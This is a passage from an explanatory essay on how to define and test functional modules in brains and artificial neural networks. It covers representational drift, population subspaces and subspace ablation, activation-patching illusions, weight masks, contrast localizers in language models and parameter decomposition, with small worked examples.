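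### When is it the same pattern?

Real patterns never return as exactly as P's does at moment 5, so this definition needs a standard for how similar two patterns must be to count as the same. A correlation threshold may be good enough for patterns that occur hours apart. Over days and weeks, a different problem is representational drift, in which the set of neurons that responds to a stimulus or takes part in a familiar task gradually changes, although the animal's behaviour stays the same.

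Suppose new neurons replace a tenth of an assembly's members every day, including a tenth of the original members that remain. Each day the assembly shares 90 percent of its members with the day before, but it has only 48 percent of its original members after a week and 12 percent after 20 days. If we require an overlap of half, it counts as the same assembly from each day to the next, but not from the first day to the last. A threshold on similarity therefore can't define identity over long periods unless we also say which earlier occurrence to compare with.

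Not all patterns drift this much. *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles* (Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste, 2021) tracked the same neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Many neurons were active in one session and not in another, but some groups kept most of their members for weeks. Some apparent drift can also come from the method, for example if a neuron leaves the microscope's view or the mouse moves differently on a later day.

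We could instead identify the module by its job, so that it stays the same module as long as it does the same thing for the same sub-task, but then its pattern no longer defines it. A compromise is to identify it by its effect on its reader neurons, the ones that receive the assembly's output. If they respond to today's members as they did to last month's, the change in membership makes no difference to the rest of the brain. This requires either that the readers' connections adjust as the members change or that the readers respond to something the old and new patterns share.

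## Directions in the activity of a whole population

Another definition of a module starts from combinations of several units' activity, such as a weighted sum. In a simple model, a reader neuron multiplies the activity of each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has two inputs and both weights are 1, it responds the same way when their activities are 2 and 0 as when they are 0 and 2, because the total is the same, even though the two patterns have no active neuron in common.

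To use this definition, we treat the activity of a whole system as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The three-unit system is at (1, 1, 0) during P, at (0, 1, 1) during Q, and at (0, 0, 0) when idle. A direction in this space is a fixed ratio of activities. Along (1, 1, 0), for instance, units 1 and 2 rise and fall together. A subspace is everything we can reach by combining a set of directions, such as a line or a plane. On this view, a module is a subspace in which activity does a distinct job, and we ablate it by removing only the activity along its directions.

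The reader neuron above measures activity along (1, 1). The change from (2, 0) to (0, 2) runs along (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), so it has no effect on the reader. An assembly could therefore drift a long way without affecting its readers, as long as it drifts at right angles to the directions they measure.

The recurring patterns of the last section are also directions, but a pattern counts as a module because of when it occurs. A direction exists even when the system has no activity along it, just as a graph's axis exists when no points lie on it. At moment 7, for example, the system has no activity along P's direction. A subspace with several dimensions can also contain many different patterns that all serve the same function.

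### Mixed selectivity

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often have mixed selectivity, as Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) discuss in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. For example, the same neuron might respond to the colour of a stimulus, the current rule and the direction of the next eye movement. Someone who examined these neurons one at a time would probably conclude that the area has no modules.

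Two variables can be separable in the activity of a population even when every neuron mixes them. Suppose a task has two variables, *a* and *b*. Relative to its average, neuron 1 has an activity of *a* + *b*, and neuron 2 has *a* − *b*. Silencing either neuron damages the information about both variables. But half the sum of the two activities is *a*, and half the difference is *b*, so *a* lies along the direction (1, 1) and *b* along (1, −1). If we remove the activity along (1, 1), we lose *a* and keep *b* intact.

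This works because each neuron adds its variables. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, a neuron's response to one variable depends on another, as when it becomes active only if *a* and *b* are both present. Rigotti and colleagues argued that such neurons are useful because they let a weighted sum of the population's activity compute more functions. For example, if *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, no weighted sum of the two gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If a third neuron computes *ab*, the sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab* does. But activity that represents *ab* depends on both variables, so we can't assign it to a separate subspace for either one.

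How much nonlinear selectivity the brain has is an empirical question. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it compares.

### One network, many tasks

Teaching an animal many tasks takes a long time, so researchers have used artificial networks to study how one system divides its units among many tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, such as remembering a direction, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus.

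For each unit and task, they calculated the task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across the task's stimuli. They then grouped units with similar variances across the 20 tasks and found more than ten clusters in their main network. One was specialised for tasks that require an opposite response, and another took part in comparing two stimuli, whether or not there was a delay between them. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes that several tasks share rather than to individual tasks.

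Task variance can miss units that a task needs. Unit 2's activity is constant whenever P runs, so its variance for P is zero, but P fails without it.

The number of clusters also depended on the networks' activation function, which converts a unit's summed input into its activity. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings, and this one mattered most. More than 80 percent of networks with softplus or a similar function, which lets activity rise without limit but never go below zero, had more than five clusters. Most networks with tanh, which keeps activity between −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh that cannot go below zero, had only two, the minimum the method allowed.

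Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked at how activity moves through the space. They searched for fixed points, states where activity stays constant while the input does. For example, a network that has to remember a direction develops an approximate ring of fixed points, and the position on the ring stores the direction. During the delay, the ring lies at right angles to the output weights, so the network can remember the direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts and the stored direction reaches the output.

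Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motifs" for structures in a network's activity such as rings and fixed points. In networks trained on 15 tasks, the tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, while two that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. Silencing one cluster of units impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The silencing distorted the fixed points while the network was responding, but not while it was receiving the stimulus.

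They also found clusters in the tanh networks, but these were "simply not aligned to unit axes". Their explanation is that motifs that might interfere with each other need to be at right angles. Two directions are at right angles if the products of their values on each unit add up to zero. If activity can't be negative, this happens only when no unit is active in both, which favors giving each motif its own units. If activity can be negative, two motifs can share units and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Yang and colleagues found few clusters in most networks with the non-negative version of tanh.

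A motif is also more than a subspace. In one network, the inputs were identical before the stimulus and during the memory delay, so the fixed points were too. But activity started from a different place in each period, so it settled at a central point before the stimulus and on the ring during the delay. Knowing the directions activity can take would not be enough to tell which of these jobs the network was doing.

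### Three nested tests

To find out whether the tanh networks really had modules off the unit axes, someone had to remove them and see what failed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) did this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply the list of activities, *h*, by a matrix *M* to get a new list of coordinates:

*z* = *Mh* = [*z<sub>A</sub>*, *z<sub>B</sub>*, *z<sub>res</sub>*]

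The first block of coordinates is for task A, the second is for task B, and the remainder holds everything else. What counts as a module depends on which matrices we allow:

- **Permutation.** The matrix only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
- **Rotation.** The matrix can turn the axes but must keep them at right angles and leave all lengths unchanged.
- **Bounded linear map.** The matrix can also stretch and slant the axes, as long as it is reversible. Its condition number, which is the greatest amount by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest, must stay below a limit.

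Every permutation is a rotation, if we count reflections as rotations, and every rotation is a linear map with a condition number of 1. A system that passes a stricter test should therefore pass the looser ones too.

Saha and colleagues trained each matrix so that a simple readout could produce the right answers for task A from *z<sub>A</sub>* alone, and for task B from *z<sub>B</sub>* alone. Then they ran the network on new trials. At every time step they converted its activity to the new coordinates, set one block to zero, converted it back, and let the network continue. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

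DDI = max[ min(Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>sel</sup>, Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>sel</sup>) − max(Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>col</sup>, Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>col</sup>), 0 ]

Removing task 1's block lowers accuracy on task 1 by Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>sel</sup> (the intended drop), and removing the other block lowers it by Δ<sub>1</sub><sup>col</sup> (the collateral drop). The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two collateral drops, or zero if the result is negative.

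In one task, for example, a neural network receives noisy information about motion and colour, and a signal indicates which of the two it should report.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the collateral drops average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so if removal reduces a network to guessing, the highest possible index here is about 0.37, and 0.28 is about three-quarters of that.

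These results come from ten tanh networks and a linear map. Permutations and rotations gave scores near zero for subspaces of any size. The linear map's score rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, out of 256.

Saha and colleagues also removed the single direction that best predicted the motion signal and the one that best predicted the colour signal. Each direction accounted for over three-quarters of the variance in its signal, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So information can be easy to read along a direction that the network doesn't need for the task.

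The main test used networks trained on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. The two tasks in the table below share no computation, because one requires responding opposite to a stimulus and the other requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Separation | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

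The first row assigns units by their task variance. A search for a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The score of 0.00 means that the collateral damage from silencing units was at least as large as the smaller intended drop, not that silencing them had no effect. The network's response counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be right a fifth of the time and the highest score we could expect is about 0.8. The softplus networks score close to that, while the tanh networks are clearly modular by the looser tests but less cleanly than the softplus networks.

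In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation, although every rotation is also a linear map. This can happen because training optimizes the subspace to contain the right answers, not to have a high index. A small difference between two rows therefore reflects the search for a matrix more than it reflects the network.

The test did not separate tasks that share a computation. When the second task was the same comparison with a delay added, or with a distracting stimulus to ignore, the highest index for any linear map was 0.05. Those networks could still have modules, such as one for comparing stimuli and another for memory, because removing the comparison module would damage both tasks and lower the index. The test measures whether one whole task can be damaged without the other, so to find shared modules we would have to compare sub-tasks.

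### The three units again

P's direction, (1, 1, 0), and Q's direction, (0, 1, 1), are 60 degrees apart because both involve unit 2. To remove P's direction at right angles, we subtract the part of the activity that lies along (1, 1, 0). For Q's activity, that part is (½, ½, 0), which leaves (−½, ½, 1). The squared length falls from 2 to 1.5, so Q keeps 75 percent of it. Unit 2 is now at half strength, and unit 1's activity is negative, which it never is in the table. We don't know whether Q would still work.

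A slanted projection avoids this. To remove P, we multiply (1, 1, 0) by unit 1's activity and subtract the result from the population's activity. Unit 1 is at 1 during P, so this removes everything, and at 0 during Q, so it removes nothing. Doing the same with unit 3 and (0, 1, 1) removes Q and leaves P unchanged. One linear map that does this has the coordinates *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>, and its condition number is about 3.7. The system gets a perfect index of 1.

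If we put unit 1 in P's block, unit 3 in Q's block and unit 2 in the remainder, units 1 and 3 give a perfect double dissociation. The index is then 1 by unit, the strictest test, as it was by linear map, even though the system had seemed to be modular by linear map but not by rotation or by unit.

What counts as a module here depends on whether a module must contain everything its sub-task uses. If it need not, the modules are units 1 and 3, and unit 2 is a leftover that both sub-tasks depend on. If it must, P's module has to include P's share of unit 2's activity, and only a slanted map can separate that share from Q's. Saha and colleagues require each block to contain enough information to give the task's answers. Unit 1 meets this requirement in a sense, because it shows whether P is running, but it can't run P by itself. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder lowered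 accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, much as silencing unit 2 stops both P and Q.

The slanted projection also assumes that activities add. If P and Q ran together and produced (1, 2, 1), subtracting P's pattern, (1, 1, 0), would leave Q's pattern, (0, 1, 1), intact. But if unit 2 can only be on or off, the joint activity is (1, 1, 1), and the same subtraction leaves (0, 0, 1), so unit 2 is off and Q fails. A linear separation that is perfect when the sub-tasks run one at a time could therefore fail when they run together.

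### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to trained vision and language models. In the vision models, they looked for one subspace for an image's content (the scene) and another for its style (the colours and texture). They rendered each photograph in many painting styles, then trained the map to place images of the same scene close together in the first subspace and images in the same style close together in the second.

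The researchers tested these subspaces by measuring retrieval. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted the matches. They did not remove the subspaces and measure what the model could no longer do. The table gives the results for one vision model, Swin-Base.

| Kind of map | Style matches: style subspace ÷ content subspace | Content matches: content subspace ÷ style subspace |
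| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family even a linear map hardly separated the two. In language models, the subspaces were for syntax and meaning, and linear maps and rotations again did much better than permutations.

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but they ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models, the experiments show that a linear map can separate two kinds of information. They don't show that the models process the two separately, or that removing the content subspace would stop a model recognising objects while leaving its use of texture intact. Saha and colleagues describe testing this by ablation as a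 natural next step.

They also used the subspaces to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in later areas, which are involved in recognising objects. This evidence about what the subspaces represent makes the separation less likely to be arbitrary, but it doesn't show what either system needs.

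### Subspaces that monkeys reuse

If each module corresponds to a sub-task, the same subspace should appear in every task that includes that sub-task. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two monkeys trained to switch among three tasks. In each task, the monkey saw a coloured shape and moved its eyes to one of four targets.

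| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

Task C1 requires the same judgement as C2 and uses the same pair of targets as S1. Tafazoli and colleagues recorded neurons in five brain regions, including 480 in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and trained classifiers to read the stimulus or the response from the activity. Individual neurons in all five regions had mixed selectivity.

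A classifier trained on prefrontal activity to tell red from green during C2 could also do so during C1. The monkeys moved their eyes to different targets in the two tasks, so the classifier was not just detecting the planned movement. A classifier trained to identify the response during S1 also worked during C1. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to represent colour in one shared subspace and the response in another.

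During C1, the colour became readable in its shared subspace about 63 milliseconds before the response became readable in its own subspace. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later response signal, but only for the pair of targets that C1 uses. During C2, colour predicted the response for the other pair. So the tasks appear to differ in how they connect the subspaces.

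The tasks also differ in how strongly they engage each subspace. The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task had started. When C1 followed a sequence of S1 and then C2, they gradually switched from judging shape to judging colour. Between about the 40th and 110th trials, the shared colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64 to 69 percent, while the shape classifier's fell from 53 to 49 percent (chance is 50 percent). Activity for the two colours moved further apart, and activity for the two shapes moved closer together. Tafazoli and colleagues interpret this as the brain turning up the relevant subspace and turning down the irrelevant one, guided by the monkey's belief about the task. The changes in accuracy are small, but a separate measure of that belief, taken from prefrontal activity before each stimulus, rose along with the colour signal.

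Colour classifiers transferred between tasks less well in three of the other regions and not at all in the striatum, although the response was shared in all five regions. A preprint, *Compositional architecture*, also reports a shared subspace in the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys had to look at a remembered location in one task and avoid it in the other. Activity encoded the location in largely the same subspace in both tasks, and encoded the identity of the task in another subspace at right angles to it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* found that four tasks had largely overlapping subspaces in artificial networks trained on five kinds of economic choice. The fifth task, which presented the options one after another and required memory, had a nearly separate subspace.

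Tafazoli and colleagues decoded neural activity but did not silence any of it. A classifier can transfer between tasks if their subspaces overlap, even if they are not identical. The colour directions might also be unnecessary for the task, since Saha and colleagues' networks performed equally well without the best-predicting directions, which carried the relevant information. This is less likely here because the colour signal predicts the response trial by trial, but a third factor, such as how attentive the monkey was, could strengthen both the signal and the response. The direct test would be to disturb activity along the colour directions alone and check whether performance drops on C1 and C2 but not on S1. Silencing the whole area wouldn't help, since it would remove all the subspaces at once.

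### Separations that the system does not use

The more freedom we give a map, the less it means when the map separates two things. For any two subspaces that meet only at zero, some invertible linear map makes them perpendicular, however small the angle between them. Two random 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at zero, so the existence of a separating map isn't enough to show that two subspaces are functionally separate.

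The limit on the condition number matters because removing one direction while sparing another can magnify errors in the activity. If the two directions are at an angle θ, a slanted projection that does this magnifies some errors by a factor of at least 1/sin θ. This minimum is about 1.15 at 60 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees. In some settings of their vision experiments, Saha and colleagues' maps reached condition numbers of about 10,000, though they also found separate subspaces with much lower condition numbers.

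Several controls tested whether flexibility alone could produce these results. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261 in this experiment, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In another control, the method was tested on separating the exact content of an image of a digit from which digit it was. It failed, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

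These controls make it very unlikely that the separation is an accident of fitting, but they don't rule out a subtler problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes in activation patching. In this method, researchers run a network on one input and replace its activity in a chosen subspace with the activity from another input. If the output changes as if a feature of the input had changed, they may conclude that the subspace holds that feature. The paper shows that the same effect can come from a subspace that the network doesn't normally use, because the intervention activates a "dormant parallel pathway".

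A small example network has three hidden units, U, V and W. U and W both copy the input, but U has no connection to the output. V connects to the output with weight 2 but is zero for every input. W connects to the output with weight 1, so the output is W + 2V, which normally equals the input. We then intervene along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines U and V.

| | U | V | W | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
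| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 5, direction removed | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, the patch makes the output 5, as if the input had been 5. But the network really uses W, which the patch didn't touch. The direction has this effect because U varies with the input and V can influence the output, although neither does both. The last row shows that ablation can mislead us in the same way. Removing the direction sets the output to zero for every input, so the direction looks essential, even though deleting U and V wouldn't change the output.

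Controls that use random maps or shuffled answers would not reliably expose this illusion. A random direction is unlikely to combine U and V in the right proportions, and shuffling the answers destroys the relation between U and the input, which the illusion depends on. A map trained on the true answers could still find the misleading direction, and would then look much better than either control.

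In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive explanations that we would want to accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the subspaces. Their argument has some merit. If a network stores one feature across many units, some of those units may well have little influence on the output, and a good description of the feature could still include them. Makelov and colleagues themselves don't reject subspace patching, but say that it needs additional evidence.

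A useful check is to split the direction into the part that can affect later units and the part that can't, then patch only the part that can. In the example, that part is V alone. V is zero for both inputs, so patching it does nothing and the apparent effect disappears. If we had chosen W, the effect would remain. This split is easy when a single set of weights leads to the output. It is harder in a recurrent network, where activity with no immediate effect may have an effect several steps later.

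We can also compare the altered activity with the network's normal activity. V is never 2 or −2.5 in normal operation, so the network never enters the states in the third and fourth rows. Saha and colleagues repeat the removal at every time step in their recurrent networks, so small distortions can build up, and we would need to check the activity after each removal. Another test would be to replace a block's activity with its activity from another trial of the same task, instead of setting it to zero. If the subspace carries the motion signal, a block from a leftward trial should change the network's motion output to leftward and leave its colour output the same.

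## Units and weights selected by task in artificial networks

A subspace describes a network's activity, which changes with every input. The weights stay fixed after training, and in an artificial network researchers can read and change all of them. We can therefore define a module as the set of weights that a sub-task needs.

Defining modules this way can separate sub-tasks that share units. Suppose the three-unit system has one input that is active for P and connects to units 1 and 2, and another that is active for Q and connects to units 2 and 3. Both sub-tasks use unit 2, but they share no incoming weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give much the same reason in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* for studying weights rather than units: a unit may do little more than carry signals for several computations, which the weights perform.

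### Learned masks

To find the weights that a sub-task needs, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask, which is a choice of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number *l<sub>i</sub>*, and keep that weight with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup>). At the start, every weight has a 90 percent chance of staying.
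3. Draw several masks at random from these probabilities, and run the masked network on examples of one sub-task only.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty, α Σ *l<sub>i</sub>*. The penalty pushes every probability down, so a weight tends to survive only if the sub-task needs it.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. The masks for adding and multiplying shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. But multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if the addition mask were entirely inside the multiplication mask, the shared weights would be only 26 percent of all the weights in use. This is one reason to test what a masked network can still do, as well as measure how much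 two masks overlap.

A second experiment tested whether a network reuses weights when it has to do the same thing twice. The network received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The table shows the results for a recurrent network. Guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
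| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that mask | 2% | 100% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two separate sets of weights. These count as two copies of one module if modules are defined by their function, but as two different modules if they are defined by their weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to route both pairs of numbers to the same weights and then send the results to different places. An ordinary network has no separate machinery for this routing, so the weights that transform the numbers must also route them.

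These were small networks, and the low reuse may not hold for the much larger ones that researchers have trained since.

### Working parts in random weights

Masking can produce a working subnetwork in an untrained network. Suppose one task needs a total connection strength of 0.5, another needs 0.4, and five parallel connections have the random weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2. A mask that keeps the first three connections gives exactly 0.5, and one that keeps the last two gives 0.4. The masks don't overlap, so they look like two specialised modules, but the whole network has a total of 0.9 and does neither task. Five weights have 32 subsets and 20 have more than a million, so a large random network has a great many subsets that could match a task well.

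When a mask works, training it may have created the part it appears to have found. Csordás and colleagues allowed their masks only to keep or remove weights, because rescaling weights could change the function, but removing them can change it too. One control is to train masks on an untrained network of the same size and measure how well they perform.

The third row of the table shows that the network could still compute *c* + *d* after the weights in the mask for *a* + *b* were removed, even though that mask was not trained to preserve *c* + *d*. This is some evidence against a chance result, because it would be unlikely to happen in a random network.

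The tests in the second and third rows measure different properties. A part is sufficient for a job if it can do the job alone, and necessary if the job fails without it. In the three-unit system, unit 1 is necessary for P but not sufficient, because P also needs unit 2. Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that compensate for each other's loss. Testing parts alone can make an unused spare look like the part that normally does the job.

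### Five arithmetic rules

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) selected weights without training a mask. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units and took two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, as input. It learned five rules at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each rule had its own seven outputs, which gave the last seven bits of the answer.

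They set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. The score of weight *q* for rule *r* is

*S<sub>r,q</sub>* = average over inputs of ‖*f<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) − *f<sub>r</sub>*<sup>(−*q*)</sup>(*x*)‖²

Here *f<sub>r</sub>*(*x*) is the rule's normal output and *f<sub>r</sub>*<sup>(−*q*)</sup>(*x*) is its output without the weight. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any that scored practically zero. Then they set all the other weights to zero at once and tested the network on all five rules.

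The selected weights alone preserved much of the network's accuracy on their own rule and less on the others. In a side experiment with three networks, they kept an average of 95 percent of the full network's accuracy on their own rule, so they are close to sufficient for that rule. This could not be inferred from the scores alone, because they come from removing one weight at a time.

The drop on the other rules is much weaker evidence of specialised hidden layers than it looks. A weight that leads only to the output for *ab* can't change the output for *a* + *b*, so its score for addition is zero. Keeping only the addition weights therefore disconnects the outputs of the other four rules, whether or not the hidden layers are specialised. Those outputs are then constant, and a well-chosen constant gets at least half the bits right, and more for squares, whose second-lowest bit is always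 0. A fairer test would keep all the output weights and select only among the hidden ones.

A second measure, *M*, gives better evidence of specialisation. Shi and colleagues calculated it for each hidden layer's incoming weights. They scored each selected weight by how its importance divides among the five rules. The score is 1 if the weight matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for just two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. *M* is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting for more.

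*M* depended strongly on a sparsity penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the loss and so pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the median *M* at the end of training was 0.28 in the first hidden layer, 0.38 in the second and 0.28 in the third. At a penalty strength of 1, it was 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. In the third layer, it was 0.88 at a strength of 5 and 0.87 at 10. The second layer stayed at intermediate values and the first remained only weakly specialised.

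This pattern makes sense, since all five rules take the same two numbers as input but have separate outputs. Much of the specialisation developed during training. At a strength of 5, *M* in the third layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000.

The form of the penalty mattered too. A penalty on the squares of the weights gave larger selected parts, lower accuracy and less specialisation in the deeper layers. This is probably because a squared penalty has little effect on weights that are already small, so many end up tiny but not zero.

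In the last experiment, Shi and colleagues connected selected parts in new ways without retraining. They ran the addition part on *a* and *b*, rounded its output to zeros and ones, and gave the result to the multiplication part along with *a*. This computes (*a* + *b*)*a*, the fifth rule. They also tried running the parts for *a*² and *ab* and adding the results. With penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both methods did at least as well on the fifth rule as the full network.

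This shows that the parts still compute their rules on inputs from a new source. The researchers chose the order and passed the results from one part to the next, so it doesn't show that the network combines the parts this way on its own. The intact network outputs sums and products too, so running it twice should also work. The selection shows that much smaller parts are enough.

Shi and colleagues report no control on untrained networks, although ranking weights is less likely to create a new function than training a mask is. They acknowledge that scoring one weight at a time can miss weights that compensate for each other, and that their rules had clear boundaries because they designed the rules themselves. They got similar results with logical rules, images of digits and a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), but large models are still untested.

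### Localizers in language models

In a large language model, nobody lists the sub-tasks in advance or gives each one its own outputs. Some researchers have borrowed both the sub-tasks and the localizer from neuroscience. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models sentences and lists of nonwords, and selected the units that best distinguished the two. The contrast was much like the one Fedorenko and colleagues used in Broca's area. Ablating these units damaged performance on language tasks much more than ablating the same number of random units. They also tried the method on reasoning and on understanding other people's minds, but the results varied from model to model.

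A larger test of these two extensions gave poor results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used 11 language models and 5 that also take images. To find units for understanding minds, they compared unit activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten about out-of-date photographs. For mathematics, they compared activity on hard and easy sums. They then set the top 1 percent of units to zero.

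Silencing the selected units did not lower accuracy significantly more than silencing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics test, silencing the least active units lowered accuracy significantly more than silencing the selected ones. On all three tests of understanding minds, silencing the units chosen by the mathematics localizer lowered accuracy more than silencing those chosen by the localizer for minds.

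Jamaa and colleagues suggest that they used too few kinds of example. The choice of control may also have contributed, because a localizer misses whatever its two conditions share, and easy sums require most of the same processing as hard sums. Some of the "least active" units may also have had large negative values, so setting them to zero would change them a lot.

Units can also be selected by their effect on the model's answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons this way for 46 tasks in six models. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers is to that neuron. The product estimates how much that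 preference would change if the neuron had its activity from the other problem.

They took the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, replaced their activity with that from the other problem, and tested the model on the remaining 45 tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
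| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These clear differences held in all six models. Han and colleagues also checked that they weren't only detecting shared vocabulary. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

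But a domain here is a loose group of neurons. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Some tasks in a domain were also very similar, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, and these probably raise the domain's average. These similar tasks do suggest that large models reuse some neurons for the same operation, whereas the network in Csordás and colleagues' double addition task did not reuse its weights in this way. The experiment also tests only whether the selected neurons are necessary, not whether they can solve a problem alone, which is unlikely for a thousandth of a model's neurons.

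### Weights as a sum of components

All these methods need someone to name the sub-tasks first. Parameter decomposition is instead meant to find the parts from the weights and ordinary inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which builds on attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, both from 2025.

The method writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum:

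*W* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub>*<sup>T</sup> + Δ

Each term *U<sub>c</sub>V<sub>c</sub>*<sup>T</sup> is a subcomponent. It measures the incoming activity along one direction, *V<sub>c</sub>*, and sends a signal along another, *U<sub>c</sub>*. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

Many sums give the same matrix, so the method searches for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. In the three-unit system, splitting the weights by unit gives one subcomponent for the weights into each unit, and P needs two of them. If we split the weights by input instead, one subcomponent reads P's input and turns on units 1 and 2, while the other reads Q's input and turns on units 2 and 3. The method favors this split because P needs only one subcomponent. At moment 7, both subcomponents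 are still in the weights but neither is in use.

A subcomponent therefore combines the two views of a module. It has a permanent place in the weights, like a brain region in tissue, but it is necessary only at certain moments, like a recurring pattern.

For each input, a second network gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1. The method then weakens the unimportant ones and checks that the model's predictions stay the same. This must hold when any combination of them is partly or completely removed. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the predictions, so both count as important. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the earlier stochastic method, which chooses the removals at random. The 2026 version also searches for the removals that change the predictions most.

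A decomposition is less likely than a mask to contain parts that are artifacts of training. Its parts have to add up to the original weights and still work after many different removals, whereas a mask has to work in only one configuration.

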